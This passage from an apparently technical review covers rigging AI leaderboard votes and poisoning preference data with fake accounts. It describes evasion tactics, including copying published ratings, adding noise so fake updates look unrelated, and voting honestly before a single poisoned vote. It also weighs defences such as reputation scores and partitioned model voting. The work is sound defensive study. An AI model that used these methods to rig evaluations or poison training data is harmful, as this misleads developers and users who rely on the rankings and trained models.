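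*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use almost every prompt to promote a target model. Because the site fits all the ratings together, a vote can help the target even when it isn't in the pair. The attacker can vote against the rival ranked just above the target, or for a model that the target has often beaten. Suppose the target's only record is 60 wins in 100 contests with model X. Its rating is then X's rating plus ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If votes in other contests raise X by 0.1, the target also rises by 0.1.

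Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3,127 votes in the other study. They count every prompt as a vote, and their figure refers to any improvement, not to reaching first place. They also ran a fairer comparison, in which an attacker who knew every model's identity used 20,000 prompts. Voting on every pair raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only on pairs that included it. Even when the target never appeared, the attacker could raise it by five or six places. Gains were smaller in a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess their identities, averaging three to five places.

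The number of votes an attacker needs also depends on how close the models are. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 ratings changed which model came first. The top two models were therefore almost tied, but the result doesn't measure how difficult an attack would be, because the researchers could choose which ratings to remove.

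### What the attack costs

Huang and colleagues estimate the attacker's total cost as:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × account price + N × action price + set-up cost

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number the site allows from each account. The brackets mean rounding up, because the attacker can only buy whole accounts. The set-up cost is what the attacker spends building the classifier, which the team estimated at no more than $440 for 200 prompts.

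The table applies the formula to the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-ranked model to first place. The study gives no price for an account or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), so these figures assume 50 cents per account and 0.2 cents per solved CAPTCHA.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Attacker's total cost | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 | None |
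| Login, with 100 prompts per account | 2,060 | $1,470 | Slight for most people |
| Login, with 10 prompts per account | 20,600 | $10,740 | Frequent visitors soon reach the limit |
| CAPTCHA for every prompt | 1 | $852 | A puzzle before every answer |
| Each prompt counts only once | 1 | About $453,000 | Votes on common questions don't count |

The first row describes a site with no protection. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a system for finding malicious users. It began adding logins and more CAPTCHAs after the researchers contacted it in August 2024.

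A limit on prompts hinders an attacker much more than a limit on votes. If the site allowed ten votes per account but unlimited prompts, the attacker would need only 313 accounts and would spend about $600 in total. A limit that resets is also weaker. With a limit of ten prompts a day, 1,000 accounts costing $500 could complete the attack in three weeks. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a level typical of honest use, such as the median, but about half of honest users would reach a limit set at the median.

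The last row of the table looks much stronger than the others because Huang and colleagues assume that every new prompt requires a new classifier, at $2.20 each. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised models even on prompts it had not seen. An attacker with such a classifier would avoid most of that expense.

Logins burden attackers more than honest users, who usually have an email address or phone number already. But they exclude people who lack what the site requires, and Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. CAPTCHAs can slow down automated voting, but they don't show that two accounts belong to different people, because one person can solve many. Some people with poor eyesight also find CAPTCHAs difficult, and AI systems can solve some of them.

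These defences protect the coding assistant much less. At the same price of $0.50 each, the attacker's twenty accounts would cost only $10. If each account were limited to five prompts and only half of those prompts produced an answer worth rating, the attacker would need 40 accounts, which would cost $20. The attacker doesn't need to build a classifier, because they can see whether the code has a permission check. Each account would have to cost $500 to raise the cost of the twenty-account attack to $10,000. Charging for each account or action is therefore a better defence against attacks that need thousands of votes than against attacks on a rarely rated subject.

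### Looking for unusual voting

A site can also look for Sybils by how they vote. Huang and colleagues begin with the probability that an ordinary user would cast each vote, which they estimate from past data. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood L of an account's whole record, and the test statistic is:

T = −2 ln L

A higher T means a less ordinary record. The site simulates many ordinary records of the same length and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high as the account's.

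In the team's experiments, this test could catch an attacker who always voted for the target and voted at random on other pairs. An attacker who consults the public leaderboard can avoid detection by voting as an average user would on every pair without the target.

The researchers' answer is to add a little random noise to the published ratings. Someone who copies them will then vote according to slightly wrong odds, which the site can detect because it knows both sets of ratings. It compares them with a likelihood ratio:

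Λ = P(votes | altered ratings) / P(votes | true ratings)

A high ratio suggests that the account is copying the leaderboard. Suppose one model really beats another 60% of the time but the altered ratings imply 50%. Each vote on that pair by a copier raises ln Λ by about 0.02 on average, so it takes about 225 votes to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. Larger changes to the ratings make copiers easier to catch but make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers. An attacker might avoid detection by calculating the true ratings from the site's published voting records.

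Tests of individual accounts also conflict with rate limits. A limit of ten votes forces the attacker to buy more accounts but leaves the site with too little evidence to judge any of them. The tests can also raise false alarms. A 1% threshold applied to all 477,322 users in the dataset could flag up to about 4,800 honest people.

Min and colleagues tested an attacker who mixed in ordinary votes. When these made up about 20% of the total, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in ranking. The team also tried discarding individual votes that went against a clear favourite, whichever account cast them. The strictest filter still let the attacker gain six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient one. It would also discard many honest votes, such as the 25% cast for a model that loses 75% of its contests with another.

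### Reports of real manipulation

Both research teams worked offline. When Huang and colleagues published their study, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum poster has claimed to have manipulated it to win bets on which model would come first. Commenters put the winnings at $10,000 to $15,000. The site's operators replied that their filters can discard an attacker's votes without the attacker noticing. Outsiders can't tell whether the votes counted, so the claim remains unverified. The claim does suggest a motive, and winnings of that size would roughly cover the $10,740 in the table.

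A better-documented dispute over the site concerns private testing rather than Sybils. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model and published only the best result. One company tested 27 before releasing a model that ranked second. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every company may test several versions. It also said the resulting bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. Every vote could have come from an honest visitor, so checking accounts for Sybils would not have helped.

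### Social graphs and personhood credentials

Social-graph methods use the links between accounts, such as friendships on a social network. They assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but can persuade only a few honest users to connect with them. In SybilGuard, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2006, one account accepts another only if random paths from the two accounts cross. Paths from Sybils seldom cross those from honest users because few links connect the two groups.

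SybilRank, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2012, starts with a few accounts known to be genuine. It assigns trust to them and spreads it along the links between accounts for a few steps. If one in 1,000 of honest users' links leads to a Sybil, about 1% of the trust reaches the attacker's accounts in ten steps, however many accounts the attacker creates. The site can then investigate the accounts that received the least trust relative to their number of links.

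The assumption fails if honest users readily accept requests from strangers. A group of twenty Sybils may also be hard to distinguish from a small circle of friends, and honest newcomers with few links can look suspicious. Most chatbots and coding assistants have no friendship graph, so their developers would have to obtain one from another service, which would reduce users' privacy.

Personhood credentials are meant to show that someone is a real person who has not registered before, without revealing who they are. One design issues them at gatherings held at the same time in different places, since nobody can attend two at once. World ID, which is already in use, scans a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. A cryptographic proof then lets the person use the credential without linking each use to the scan. To stop Sybils, a service must still recognise when the same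 credential is used again, which it can do with a code that stays the same within that service but differs on others.

An attacker who wants twenty accounts would then need credentials from twenty people, which should cost much more than 50 cents each. But some of those people may rent theirs out. Honest users may have to travel, find the right equipment or trust a company with their biometric data. False matches also become more common as enrolment grows. If each comparison of two people's irises had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a newcomer compared with 10 million others would have about a 1% chance of being wrongly rejected. Douceur's result also still applies, because whoever issues the credentials is the trusted authority.

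### When Sybils stop looking alike

A developer that can't verify identities might still look for accounts that behave too much alike. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this idea in federated learning, which lets hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them. An attacker who registers many fake hospitals can outweigh the real ones in the average.

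The team divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored 0.874 with ordinary averaging and no attack.

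FoolsGold compares participants' past updates and gives little weight to those whose updates are too similar. When the Sybils all sent the same random update, FoolsGold reduced their weight to zero. AUC stayed at 0.888 even with fifteen Sybils and ten real hospitals.

The attacker then added separate random noise to each Sybil's update. If the noise is σ times as large as the part they share, the expected cosine similarity between two Sybils (1 for updates that point the same way, and 0 for unrelated ones) is approximately:

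1 / (1 + σ²)

FoolsGold still worked when σ was 0.3, which gives a similarity of about 0.92 between Sybils. At σ = 1, that similarity falls to 0.5. The real hospitals then resembled one another more than the Sybils did, because the hospitals were learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight. With only five Sybils in the federation, the attacker held all the weight by round 26, and AUC ended at 0.464, slightly worse than guessing.

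Whether adding noise helped the attacker depended on the defence. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, failed against ten identical Sybils but withstood noisy ones. Sybils that trained on real records with reversed labels defeated Krum and a median-based method once they made up half the participants. FoolsGold detected these Sybils because their updates were similar. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose an attack to suit it. A later section explains how medians limit influence and where they fail.

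The same problem could arise with ratings. Honest programmers who like the same correct answer will vote alike, so penalising agreement could remove good evidence. Sybils, meanwhile, can add unrelated votes to look different from one another.

Tertulino and colleagues also tested an identity gate, in which a licensing body or similar authority gives each real hospital a credential and the system rejects updates from anyone else. The gate kept out every Sybil, and AUC was 0.873, essentially the same as without an attack. The checks added about 1% to training time on a local machine. Recording them on the main Ethereum blockchain would have cost about $28 a round, compared with 14 cents on a network built on top of it.

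The gate could not stop hospitals with valid credentials from poisoning their own updates. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed labels, AUC averaged 0.411 over three runs. Combining the hospitals' updates by median instead of by average brought it back to 0.893, because the two were a minority of the ten. Hospitals' identities are also unusually easy to check, since public authorities already license them. No comparable register exists for chatbot users, and many would be unwilling to join one just to rate a response.

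## Estimating how far a contributor can be trusted

Two licensed hospitals in the previous section's experiment passed the identity check but could still poison their updates. A developer therefore also needs to estimate contributor trust, which is how reliable a contributor's next contribution will be, based on evidence. A contribution may be unreliable because the account doesn't belong to a separate person, the contributor can't judge the answer, or they report something other than their own judgement.

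### Identity, competence and honesty

These problems can occur separately, as some possible raters of the coding assistant show:

| Rater | One account per person? | Can judge the code? | Reports their own judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer who approves insecure code because it runs | Yes | No | Yes |
| A security expert whom a rival company pays to approve insecure code | Yes | Yes | No |
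| An annotator who secretly lets a chatbot choose | Yes | Unknown | No |
| An expert who votes sincerely from twenty accounts | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three would pass an identity check. Both experts would pass an exam in secure coding, and the annotator might too, by using the chatbot to answer the questions. Secret use of AI is a realistic worry. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on one summarising task had used a language model, and people paid to label preferences have a similar reason to save time.

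Honesty is the hardest of the three to test because nobody else can see what a rater thinks. A correct answer shows that the rater was able and willing to give it that time, but it is weak evidence of how they will answer when they would gain by lying. Most of the methods below measure how often a contributor's reports are right, which combines competence and honesty in one number.

### Questions with known answers

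The most direct method is to mix unmarked questions that experts have already answered into each annotator's work and count how many the annotator gets right. The developer can then exclude poor performers or give their labels less weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends such calibration tasks and periodic audits because annotators' standards drift over time. A single screening test, like the one OpenAI's contractors took, can't detect this drift.

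A short test misclassifies many annotators. Suppose that to pass a ten-question test, annotators must choose the better of two answers at least nine times. Only about 1% of people who guess at random will pass, but 62% of annotators who are right 80% of the time will fail.

The known-answer questions must also cover the subject under attack. Suppose 5% of comparisons about file permissions have known answers, and an attacker with twenty accounts gives five wrong labels from each. The attacker will almost certainly fail at least one check, but only about 23% of the accounts will fail any. If none of the known-answer questions concerns file permissions, the attacker can answer all of them honestly and every account will look excellent. An attacker can also compare the questions shown to several accounts to work out which ones are reused.

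Known answers exist only where experts agree on what is right. As the textbook points out, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither is mistaken. The method also suits paid annotators better than users, because users write their own prompts. To test users, the developer would have to check a sample of the answers they had already rated.

### Turning a record into a score

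Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a simple way to score a record in *The Beta Reputation System*, which they designed for online traders. For a contributor with r right answers and s wrong ones, the score is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula initially assumes that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a new account scores 1/2. An account with four right answers out of five scores 5/7, or about 0.71. This is lower than the raw 80% because five answers only partly outweigh the initial assumption.

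The score is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible accuracy is. The last column below gives the range that contains the true accuracy with 95% probability.

| Record | Score | Plausible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New account | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 4 right out of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| 499 right out of 698 | 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.75 |

After four right answers out of five, there is still an 11% chance that the contributor is wrong more often than right. A developer who looks only at the score would treat this account like the one with 698 answers.

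Even the narrow range in the last row holds only if the next question resembles the earlier ones. A good record of judging the wording of poems is little evidence that someone will judge file permissions well. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of the errors, so someone who makes scattered mistakes can get the same score as someone who is wrong only about one company's products.

### Estimating error rates from disagreement

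In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three people each answer the same large set of yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. If two of them have accuracies p and q, the rate at which they agree satisfies:

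2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Ann and Bob agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cal 66%, and Bob and Cal 62%, then their accuracies could be 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. Agreement alone can't rule out the second solution, in which all three are usually wrong, so the method has to assume that raters are right more often than not.

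Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the full method to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They gave each annotator a table with the probability of each possible label (A is better, B is better, or a tie) for each possible true preference. Such a table can represent habits as well as accuracy, for example a tendency to call close contests ties. The calculation runs as follows:

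1. Start with provisional answers, such as the share of votes for each label.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by counting how often their labels match those answers, with uncertain answers counting in proportion to their probability.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that votes from more accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

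Suppose Ann prefers the safe code and two other raters prefer the insecure code. If Ann's estimated accuracy is 90% and theirs is 60%, her vote multiplies the odds in favour of the safe code by 9, while each of theirs divides them by 1.5. The safe code is then four times as likely as the insecure code to be the right choice, despite losing the vote. When the tables are next updated, Ann gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer on this question and the others get 0.2 each.

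In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the average reliability score was 0.646, where random labelling would give about 0.33. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. As with the Beta score, a low score based on so little data is weak evidence that an annotator is unreliable.

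A second dataset had no annotator IDs, so the team treated labels in the same position across records as one person's work. The scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but different people may have filled the same position, so the range is weak evidence about individual annotators.

Huang and colleagues then trained models on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. With DPO, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a test of difficult user requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The experiment dealt with inconsistent annotators and did not test attackers.

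They also argue that the method doesn't unfairly penalise annotators who labelled many ambiguous comparisons. The formulas don't seem to support this. The method gives each annotator a single set of error rates for easy and hard comparisons, and when its estimate of the answer is uncertain, it counts any vote as partly wrong. An annotator who received mostly ambiguous comparisons would therefore look less reliable than an equally good colleague who received easier ones.

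Another approach estimates reliability while training the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that multiply the reward gap by a separate number β for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

If the gap is 1.39, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 80% of the time, and one with β = 2 chooses it 94% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. An annotator with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer, but the model can still get information from their votes by reversing them. A sensible attacker would vote honestly on most subjects to avoid being so predictable.

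### Trust that passes between accounts

Contributors can also judge one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to do this in file-sharing networks. Each computer scores every other computer it has dealt with by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, and sets negative scores to zero. It then divides each score by the sum of all its scores, so that they add up to one and it can't inflate another computer's reputation by reporting an enormous score.

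The system combines these local opinions, giving more weight to the opinions of trusted computers. It repeats one calculation until the trust values stop changing:

new trust = (1 − a) × trust received from others + a × trust from a fixed starting list

The starting list contains a few computers the designers already trust, and *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. Kamvar and colleagues stress that this list is essential because it keeps a group whose members vouch only for one another from accumulating trust indefinitely. Suppose outsiders mistakenly give such a group 1% of their trust in each round. The group ends up with about 8% of all trust if *a* is 0.1, but eventually gets all of it if *a* is 0.

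In simulations where 40% of the computers belonged to a hostile group, 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. But the method assumes that a computer that supplies genuine files will also rate others honestly. Kamvar and colleagues simulated "spies" that violated this assumption by supplying genuine files and using the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices. The attackers then needed about 400 genuine uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker supplied a mixture of genuine and fake files.

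A company could use a similar calculation for annotators who review one another's labels, with its own experts as the starting list. Chatbot users don't normally judge each other, so there would be no opinions to combine.

### Rewarding honest reports

Peer prediction is meant to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answer. In the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the system uses one rater's report to forecast another's and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is. If the other rater is honest and the system's assumptions are correct, an honest report earns the first rater the highest expected payment.

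This differs from paying raters for agreement, which can reward a lazy rater as much as an honest one. Suppose 90% of code samples are safe and two honest raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of samples. A lazy rater who always votes "safe" also agrees with an honest rater 82% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a way around this in 2013. Their method subtracts two raters' agreement on different questions, which can only reflect general habits, from their agreement on the same question. The honest pair agrees on different questions about 70% of the time, leaving a reward of about 0.12. For the lazy rater, agreement on different questions is still 82%, so the reward is zero.

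Raters who coordinate can still exploit peer prediction. Suppose they approve only the samples whose file names begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half the samples qualify. Their votes always match on the same sample and match half the time on different ones, so their reward is 0.5, about four times what honest raters earn, although their votes contain no information about the code. Peer prediction also does little to deter an attacker who values the insecure code more than the payment.

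### Good behaviour until the vote that matters

An attacker can earn trust through honest behavior and then exploit it in a single attack. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from praising each other and partly from earlier honest sales. The sale fell through after the buyer became suspicious, but nothing in the ratings had pointed to fraud.

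The Beta score reacts slowly when a reliable contributor starts giving wrong answers. An account with 100 right answers scores 0.99, and one wrong answer lowers the score only to 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail suggest a forgetting factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the old totals whenever a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a long perfect record gives a score of 0.92, and three wrong answers in a row lower it to 0.69. Forgetting also erases old offences, and it can't stop the first bad vote, because the score falls only after someone discovers that vote.

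They also propose giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions, so that a trader can't build a reputation on trivial sales. For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be to let contributors earn trust on security questions only by answering other security questions correctly. The attacker would then have to do some useful security work first, but could still follow an honest vote with a dishonest one on an equally serious question.

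Rare attacks are especially hard to detect. Kamvar and colleagues consider a computer that sends a virus once in every 100 uploads, and say that EigenTrust doesn't address this case. The computer's 99% success rate would look excellent even though the other 1% of its uploads could do great harm.

### Abandoning a bad record

An account with 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones has a Beta score of 0.23, but its owner can open a new account and start again at 0.5. The new account may cost very little, as the previous section showed.

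*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but anyone can take a new name for free. If people treat newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept bad treatment from established players for a while, because a cheater who starts again under a new name then loses more than they gained by cheating. This is unfair to genuine newcomers, and it wastes some of the benefit of cooperation, about 5% if a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better when the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes.

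A developer could similarly penalize new accounts by lowering their starting score. If every new account began as if it had already given eight wrong answers, it would score 0.1 instead of 0.5. Rejoining would no longer help the account that had fallen to 0.23. But an honest newcomer with four right answers out of five would score only 0.33 instead of 0.71.

EigenTrust gives newcomers a trust score of zero but directs 10% of downloads to computers with that score so that they can earn trust. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could fill this group with Sybils and discard each one after its first fake upload. Honest newcomers would then rarely be chosen and could not build a reputation.

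Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which would let people trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest users. They prefer an anonymous identifier that each person can obtain only once per community, much like the personhood credentials described earlier.

### When the majority is wrong

Methods that learn from agreement can fail completely when a majority of raters collude. Suppose five honest raters and twenty Sybils answer the same yes-or-no questions, and every Sybil gives the wrong answer while every honest rater gives the right one. A Dawid-Skene calculation that starts from the vote shares gives each wrong answer a probability of 80%, so it estimates the Sybils' accuracy at 80% and the honest raters' at 20%. In the next round, an honest vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer, and the estimate of the Sybils' accuracy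 soon approaches 100%.

An attacker needs a majority only among the accounts that rate the chosen subject, such as file permissions. If the Sybil accounts vote honestly on other subjects, their good general record gives their votes on this one extra weight.

A trusted set, a small body of verified data that filtering or training may use, can help by providing evidence that the accounts in question did not supply. Even a few verified answers on file permissions would show that the Sybils' answers were wrong. EigenTrust's starting list serves the same purpose.

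The majority can be wrong even when nobody colludes. Suppose nine programmers approve a piece of code and one security expert, who has noticed a missing permission check, rejects it. Even if the method is given the correct accuracy rates, 95% for the expert and 70% for each of the others, it will favour the majority by about 108 to 1 because it treats the nine approvals as independent evidence. If all nine missed the problem for the same reason, their approvals should count as about one vote, and the odds should favour the expert by about 8 to 1. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot create the same problem, because they will share its mistakes.

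If this happens often, the method lowers the expert's score and gives the expert's next warning even less weight. Scoring people separately on each subject would help, but only if the developer has some verified answers on that subject. Without them, the expert's score for security would still be low.

On matters of taste, someone who disagrees with the majority may not be wrong. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. A person who consistently prefers short answers will look unreliable if most people prefer long ones. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that training on preferences acts as a voting rule, even when developers don't think of it that way. Reducing a dissenter's weight therefore changes whose preferences shape the model's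 behaviour, as well as removing some errors.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. It limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the worst-case harm to an honest user doesn't depend on how many users there are. The system helps people decide whom to deal with, so different groups can make different choices. But a developer who trains one model for everyone still has to choose between the groups' preferences or teach the model to adapt to each user.

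### Spending only earned influence

The influence limiter gives each rater a trust score that limits their effect on a recommender system. Resnick and Sami, who summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), designed it for systems that predict whether a person will like a film, book or other item. Each new rating changes the prediction. When the person later rates the item, the system calculates whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse and adjusts that rater's score accordingly. A rater can never risk doing more damage than their score allows.

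Every account starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the total damage they are allowed to do. Suppose the coding assistant's developer uses this method to predict whether code will pass a security review, with n = 20 and c = 1. The prediction starts at 0.5, and damage is the increase in its squared error, which can't exceed 1.

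A new account has a balance of 0.05. If its rating would normally raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, the system moves it only 5% of the way, to 0.52. If the code passes, the squared error falls by about 0.02 and the balance rises to 0.07. If the code fails, the error rises by about 0.02 and the balance drops to 0.03. An account that makes ratings like this one and is right every time needs ten checked ratings to gain full influence. At five ratings a month, that would take two months, even if a reviewer checked every one.

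The drawback of this delay is that the system at first ignores most of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). With c at 1, preparing for 1,000 fake accounts instead of 20 would slightly more than double this upper bound.

They also proved that any system with the same protection must sometimes lose about this much information, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed person from a lucky guesser. If there is no limit on fake accounts, a system can be safe only by ignoring everyone's ratings.

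Unlike agreement-based scores, the influence limiter doesn't need an honest majority. A lone expert gains influence whenever a later review confirms their warning, however many people disagreed. The limiter also gives raters who want influence a reason to be honest. But it only works if the later review is trustworthy. If the developer replaced the security review with other users' thumbs-up votes, accounts could gain influence by predicting which insecure code people would like.

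The guarantee also covers only net damage over all items, and it counts an error about a broken menu the same as an error about a security hole. Accounts can therefore still gain influence by rating harmless code correctly, then use it on a vote that matters more. After ten correct ratings on harmless code, each of the twenty accounts could push one prediction about dangerous code from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9. Resnick and Sami measure only the immediate change to a prediction and leave later effects for future work. When a developer trains a model on ratings, most of the effect comes later, in answers to prompts that the rater never saw.

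## Limiting the influence of each contributor

A developer can also skip judging contributors and set an influence bound, which limits how far one contributor, or a set number of them, can change the trained model. The bound applies equally to everyone, unlike the influence limiter's allowance, which grows with a good record.

Suppose five honest people score an answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on a scale with no upper or lower limit, and each attacker scores it −20. The table compares the mean, the median (the middle score) and a trimmed mean, which here drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the rest.

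| Attackers | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −4.4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | −7.9 | 1 | −7.2 |
| 5 | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.3 |
| 6 | −10.1 | −20 | −10.9 |

Two attackers pull the mean down to −4.4 but move the median only from 2 to 1, and even if they submitted scores of −2,000, the median would not move further. Once there are as many attackers as honest people, the median falls to −9.5, and a sixth attacker brings it to the score the attackers submitted. The trimmed mean fails as soon as there are more attackers than scores dropped from one end. These rules therefore work only if something else limits the number of false accounts.

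### Caps on each account

The simplest limit is a cap on how many of each account's ratings enter training. A cap of five would force the coding assistant's attacker to use twenty accounts, which cost only $10 at the price assumed earlier. The cap would also discard useful data from honest programmers who submit more than five ratings.

A cap on each account's ratings per subject would be stricter. If each account could submit only one rating about file permissions, the attacker's 20 accounts could submit 20 ratings on that subject instead of 100. The 60 honest ratings would all still count if they came from different people. But the developer has to choose the subjects in advance, and an attacker could pick one that isn't on the list.

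### Where medians help

A median gives little protection to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, because nobody can cast an extreme vote and the median is whichever vote the majority cast. If 60 honest users reject insecure code and 100 false votes support it, the mean is 62.5% approval and the median is a thumbs-up.

Medians are more useful when contributors send numbers that could be very large, such as the weight updates in the hospital experiment. There, taking the median of each weight separately protected against two dishonest hospitals out of ten, but not against Sybils that made up half the participants.

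A minority of attackers can still influence the median. In the table, two attackers who each reported 1 would move the median to 1, just as two scores of −20 do, but their scores would look normal. Small shifts like this could add up across a model's many weights. Medians can also discard honest information, since a hospital with unusual patients may send an unusual update for good reasons. Trimming has the same drawback, and the Trim-K defence deleted thousands of honest comparisons.

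### Separate models that vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a method with a provable guarantee for image classifiers. It divides the training examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and returns the class that gets the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example changes only one group and at most one vote.

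In the worst case, one poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The number of insertions or removals that a prediction can certainly withstand is therefore:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the method subtracts one from the lead before halving it. If 35 of 50 models choose one class and 15 choose another, nine changes can't alter the result. The guarantee can't exceed k/2, even when all k models agree. It also covers backdoors, because it applies to the vote on each input, including inputs that contain a trigger.

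The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. They also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels, in which every model learns from all the images but uses only its own group's labels. The last column shows how much poisoning there could be with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

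| What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Images and labels | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Images and labels | 1,000 | 45% | None, since most answers were already wrong |
| Labels only | 50 | 91% | 25 |
| Labels only | 250 | 90% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89% | 392 |

Trusting the images made a very large difference. A company that writes its own prompts and pays people only to choose between answers is closer to the case with trusted images, while a developer whose users write the prompts is closer to the case with untrusted ones.

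The original method counts examples rather than people. If a developer assigned the attacker's 100 ratings to 50 models one at a time, the ratings would reach about 43 models. Assigning ratings by account would confine each account to one model, so 20 accounts could reach at most 20 models. The safe answer would then need a lead of more than 40 votes to be certain to win, so at least 46 of the 50 models would have to choose it.

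Running many models is slow, although training them need not be. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model smaller as the number of models grew. Training 16 small models on 1.28 million images took 2.9 hours in total, while training one large model took 5.3 hours. But the small models took six to eight times as long to classify 50,000 images.

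### Voting on text

A language model's output is harder to protect because each token depends on the tokens before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had the models vote on one token at a time, given the text they had already agreed on. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish a guarantee that no token will change from a guarantee that the model won't produce a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, since many changes in wording are harmless.

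They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Measuring how much splitting the data reduced accuracy would require a comparison with one model fine-tuned on all of it. On a single graphics processor, the response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running the models in parallel on more hardware would shorten it.

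The guarantees were much weaker for preference data, which Ghitu and Wicker split into only 20 groups. With basic voting, they could guarantee that an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one comparison. If the attacker changed nine, the average fell to less than one token.

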